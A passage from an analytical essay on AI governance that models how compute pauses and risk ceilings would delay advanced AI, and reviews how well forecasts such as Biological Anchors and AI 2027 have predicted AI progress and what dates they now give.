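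Tracking chips could help Plan A more than the example suggests. Gan assumes the secret program's compute grows as fast as the country's total, but under Plan A only about 1.5 percent of chips would be missing. Suppose the follower used all of these for research, whereas in an open program it would use half of its chips. With an elasticity of one half, its own research would run at about 17 percent of the open program's speed. In Gan's equations, it would then need about 22 months to catch up instead of 12, and the agreement would work until about month 49 of a five-year pause. If the hidden stock didn't grow, the time to respond would stop shrinking.

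A more dangerous race can make an agreement harder to enforce. When Gan assumes an 80 percent chance of catastrophe from racing, a country that discovers cheating would initially rather keep waiting than restart its own program, so its threat to restart is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement then lasts only until month 10.4.

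The definition of losing also matters. Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as the other overtakes it. But in the basic example, even if the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and nobody responds, the leader still reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI first, in month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower only if it can use a temporary lead before then.

### Limiting risk instead of compute

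A government could limit danger directly, and that limit would keep its meaning as algorithms improved. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at, say, 1 percent a month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks whether a government could promise to keep such a ceiling without delaying any milestone by more than 12 months, about the time a rival would need to catch up.

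The answer depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling without further safety work. Meeting the ceiling would require halving the risk almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety, so this would take at least 17.2 months. Development can last up to 30 months, made up of the usual 18 and the 12 extra months allowed. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, meeting the ceiling would take at least 34.4 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises.

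Growth in compute weakens an agreement between rivals, but it helps a company that does safety research first. The company can put all its compute into safety research, then follow the normal development schedule with a smaller share of a larger stock. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, customers lose the least when the plan starts with 7.5 months of safety work. That loss is 4.1 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

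A risk ceiling, like the conditional rules that Amodei prefers, implies no particular delay. It makes the risk more predictable but leaves the dates uncertain, while rules that fix how companies use their compute do the reverse.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats the rival only as a deadline. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the rival keeps racing, and a risk ceiling on the leader alone raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader most when its models are already very capable, which gives the rival time to catch up. The rival's models are less safe because Gan assumes it builds up safety knowledge only half as fast as the leader would at full speed.

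## How accurate have the forecasts been, and what dates do they give now?

Turning an estimated delay into a date requires a forecast of when AI would otherwise arrive. Those forecasts have changed a lot, and since 2020 most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, while large panels still give dates around 2050 for a broader milestone.

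### Biological Anchors

Cotra's 2020 report projected each input separately, so its errors are easy to locate. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs that Cotra and Davidson used with Epoch AI's later data. Both came close on how fast spending would rise and chips would get cheaper, but they left out the growing length of training runs. Their larger error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 1.3-fold a year, when Epoch AI's figure is threefold.

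The trillion-fold gap between GPT-3 and Cotra's median requirement shows what each error cost:

| Inputs corrected | Yearly growth of effective compute | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6× | 22 years |
| Algorithmic progress | 8.3× | 13 years |
| Algorithmic progress and compute | 10.7× | 12 years |

These rows are calculated with constant growth, so they don't reproduce Cotra's median of about 2050, but they show that algorithms account for nearly all of the lost time. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the model's forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

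Cotra's evidence and her adjustment to it both pushed the date later. The evidence came from Hernandez and Brown, who measured progress toward an old, easy target in image recognition. Later research found that algorithms can improve about ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. Even the rate Hernandez and Brown found, about 1.7-fold a year, would have closed the gap in 18 years, but Cotra assumed a lower one.

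The report was also too confident, giving less than a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would arrive as early as forecasters now typically expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that it used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates. Cotra had spread her uncertainty over the compute requirement, which turned out to matter less than those rates.

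### AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, have graded its dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70 to 90 percent in August.

In the AI 2027 scenario, AI takes over coding around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. If progress runs at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this takes 32 months (21 divided by 0.65), until December 2027. At 75 percent it happens in August 2027, and at 90 percent in March 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo gave a later date, mid-2028, because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

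The individual results varied widely:

| Quantity | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First AI developer worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest developer's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The last row comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

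The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, which gave 58 to 66 percent. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. In August they dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been far too optimistic about SWE-bench. Part of the rise from 65 percent may therefore reflect a change in scoring.

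The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent came mostly from benchmarks and data center construction. On uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, the forecasters' own estimate was only 17 percent of their prediction. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that developers' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues interpret the result as an AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. This swing within a year probably reflects both real progress and the difficulty of measuring uplift.

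AI 2027 looks much less accurate when compared with the internal data from OpenAI and Google that Naam analyzed. At 80 percent reliability, its time horizons are more than 110 times as long as those in the data. AI 2027 has therefore been accurate on revenue and fairly accurate on benchmarks, but its forecast of how much ordinary work AI can finish alone may be far off.

The scenario showed a path that its authors considered especially likely, but that was faster than their median forecasts. A pace below 100 percent therefore doesn't mean that they expected AI too soon. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030 at the time, while the group's model gave December 2028.

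### Other forecasters

Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI even more than AI experts did. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

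Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that developments they promised within six months took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

Close observers have also reacted too strongly to a few months of data. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for algorithmic progress appeared earlier, cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25 to 15 percent. He expected that around the start of 2028, models would complete two-week tasks half the time. GPT-6 Astra had already reached tasks of about one work week by November 2026. At the recent pace, models would reach two weeks in early 2027.

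Greenblatt has since reversed direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he explains that he had expected time horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they seem to be about 20 times as long.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The group's median dates for the Automated Coder moved later and then earlier:

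| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 2027 | about 2030 |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

(Lifland's 2025 date is for the superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone.)

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes the December shift of roughly three to five years mainly to improvements in how the group modeled AI's contribution to research, rather than to news about AI. Kokotajlo's own dates moved less, from about 2027 to 2029, according to his comment on the project's site. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite both the new time-horizon measurements and the rapid spread of coding agents as reasons for the April change.

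The ranges around the medians are wide. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80 percent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Lifland's range as June 2027 to October 2070. Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same model, but Lifland puts a much higher probability on AI progress stalling.

### Fitting the model to METR's finding

METR's assessment of Anthropic came three months later, and Lifland and colleagues use it to derive a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Applying METR's 80 percent share for AI to a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar figure (2^0.8 = 1.74). Kokotajlo's August settings had given a speed-up that large less than a 4 percent chance.

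The group kept its model and filtered the results:

1. Draw a value for each uncertain input from the ranges already in the model.
2. Simulate AI progress with those values, and repeat many times.
3. Keep only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026.
4. Read the milestone dates from the simulations that remain.

The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in these simulations is February 2027. The date is later if the simulations must also have a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because this removes those in which AI's contribution rose very steeply over the summer.

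Lifland and colleagues compared this with simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much AI uplift staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
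| Davidson's small model, if AI can keep speeding up its own software progress | 2027 |

Each forecaster in the group now thinks the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Their probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

The filtered model deserves less trust than the simple extrapolations, because filtering ignores the possibility that the model is wrong. When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, that is evidence that the model may be wrong, as well as evidence for its fastest simulations. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in the model but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

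The 1.7-fold estimate is also uncertain. AI's contribution, at an 80 percent share, would be between 1.2-fold and 2.4-fold across METR's range for overall progress. If research compute should get nearly half of the credit, as Tadepalli argues, AI's contribution falls to about 1.4-fold.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI speeds up researchers as much as they report. By his calculation, if AI made each Anthropic researcher seven times as fast, the company would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers that the latest AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent. But his estimate leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, because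 the question compared two AI models.

Google DeepMind's recovery is another reason to doubt that AI's help with research is already decisive. Its new models have nearly caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, although it reported less automation than METR found at Anthropic. If that help were decisive, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028, unless someone slows development. His view seems reasonable, since the simple methods mostly give dates in late 2027 and most of them rely on data from one company.

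### Other current forecasts

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, he means human-level ability across a broad range of mental skills, and has proposed an "Einstein test" in which an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. According to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years and called compute the biggest bottleneck, then narrowed his estimate to three to five years in June.

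Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the latest dates. It asked when most members of its panel would agree that a commercially available system met two conditions:

- It outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks they do.
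- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100. If it happens by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median of 2047.

These dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' medians to include the chance that it doesn't gives roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and 20 percent by 2039. The chance reaches 50 percent only in the late 2050s.

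The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80 percent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported one of 3.1 hours. The panel's long-range dates could still be right, because they concern the whole economy rather than software, but its record on short-range technical questions is no reason to prefer them.

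### Why the dates are decades apart

Much of the gap arises because the forecasts are for different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher could work inside one company, at great expense, without anyone outside knowing. The panel's AGI has to be on sale, affordable and better than strong professionals in every office job, and most of the panel has to agree that it meets these conditions. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is closer to the panel's definition, so the real disagreement is between its 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028 and the panel's median of around 2050.

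Forecasters also differ on how much AI will speed up its own development. When Davidson added this effect to Biological Anchors, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. In the November revision, the filtered model gives an earlier date than the straight-line trend partly because it includes further automation. But a forecaster can accept that AI research will be automated rapidly and still expect a long wait for AI that dominates other fields. METR's evidence covers only AI research, so it can't show whether progress there will carry over to other fields.

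The forecasts also differ partly because they treat policy differently. The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen without a deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel when AGI will arrive without telling them to ignore regulation, so a panelist who expects governments to slow AI development should give a later date. Hassabis doesn't say whether his forecast accounts for policy, at least in the reported interview.

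Suppose two forecasters agree that a milestone has a 60 percent chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody intervenes, and that there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to rule this out. One reports 60 percent, assuming no slowdown. The other averages over both possibilities and reports 0.75 × 60 = 45 percent. They have the same beliefs, but only the first forecast is a suitable baseline for estimating the slowdown's effect.

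Averaging policy in also requires political forecasting, which has gone badly. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Its technical predictions, such as chatbots that reason in written notes and then become agents, mostly came true, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. *AI 2027* has a similar weakness. It predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, but by August its authors saw no sign of this.

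### What the errors mean for estimated delays

A model that predicts dates accurately may still estimate delays badly. Two models could both predict that the milestone in the opening example, which needs 1,000 times more effective compute, will arrive in 2.9 years. In the first, compute grows 3.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. In the second, compute grows sevenfold a year and algorithms improve 1.5-fold. The arrival date alone couldn't show which model was right, but if a policy halved the exponential growth rate of compute, the delay would be 13 months in the first model and 25 months in the second.

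Cotra's Biological Anchors uses growth rates at which a one-off halving of compute delays any milestone by 6.5 months. At the rates Epoch AI has measured, the delay is 3.5 months. A forecaster who trusted Cotra's inputs in 2020 would therefore have expected advanced AI too late and overestimated the delay from halving compute.

The AI Futures Model has made its largest errors on AI's contribution to research, and that contribution strongly affects the estimates for limits on companies. If the filtered simulations attribute gains to AI that came from extra research compute, the model will probably underestimate the delay from a research compute cap and overestimate the delay from a waiting period. Waiting causes a longer delay when each new model greatly speeds up research. By the logarithmic formula given earlier, overestimating the total speed-up by a factor of two adds 42 days to the estimated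 delay from a 60-day wait.

Errors in the baseline date also change how much a policy with a fixed starting date would delay a milestone. A 15 percent cap beginning in January 2027 would start one month before the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in the filtered median, but about 18 months before if the trend in reported uplift is a better guide. If the cap roughly halved the pace of research, it would delay that milestone by about a month in the first case and by most of a year or more in the second.
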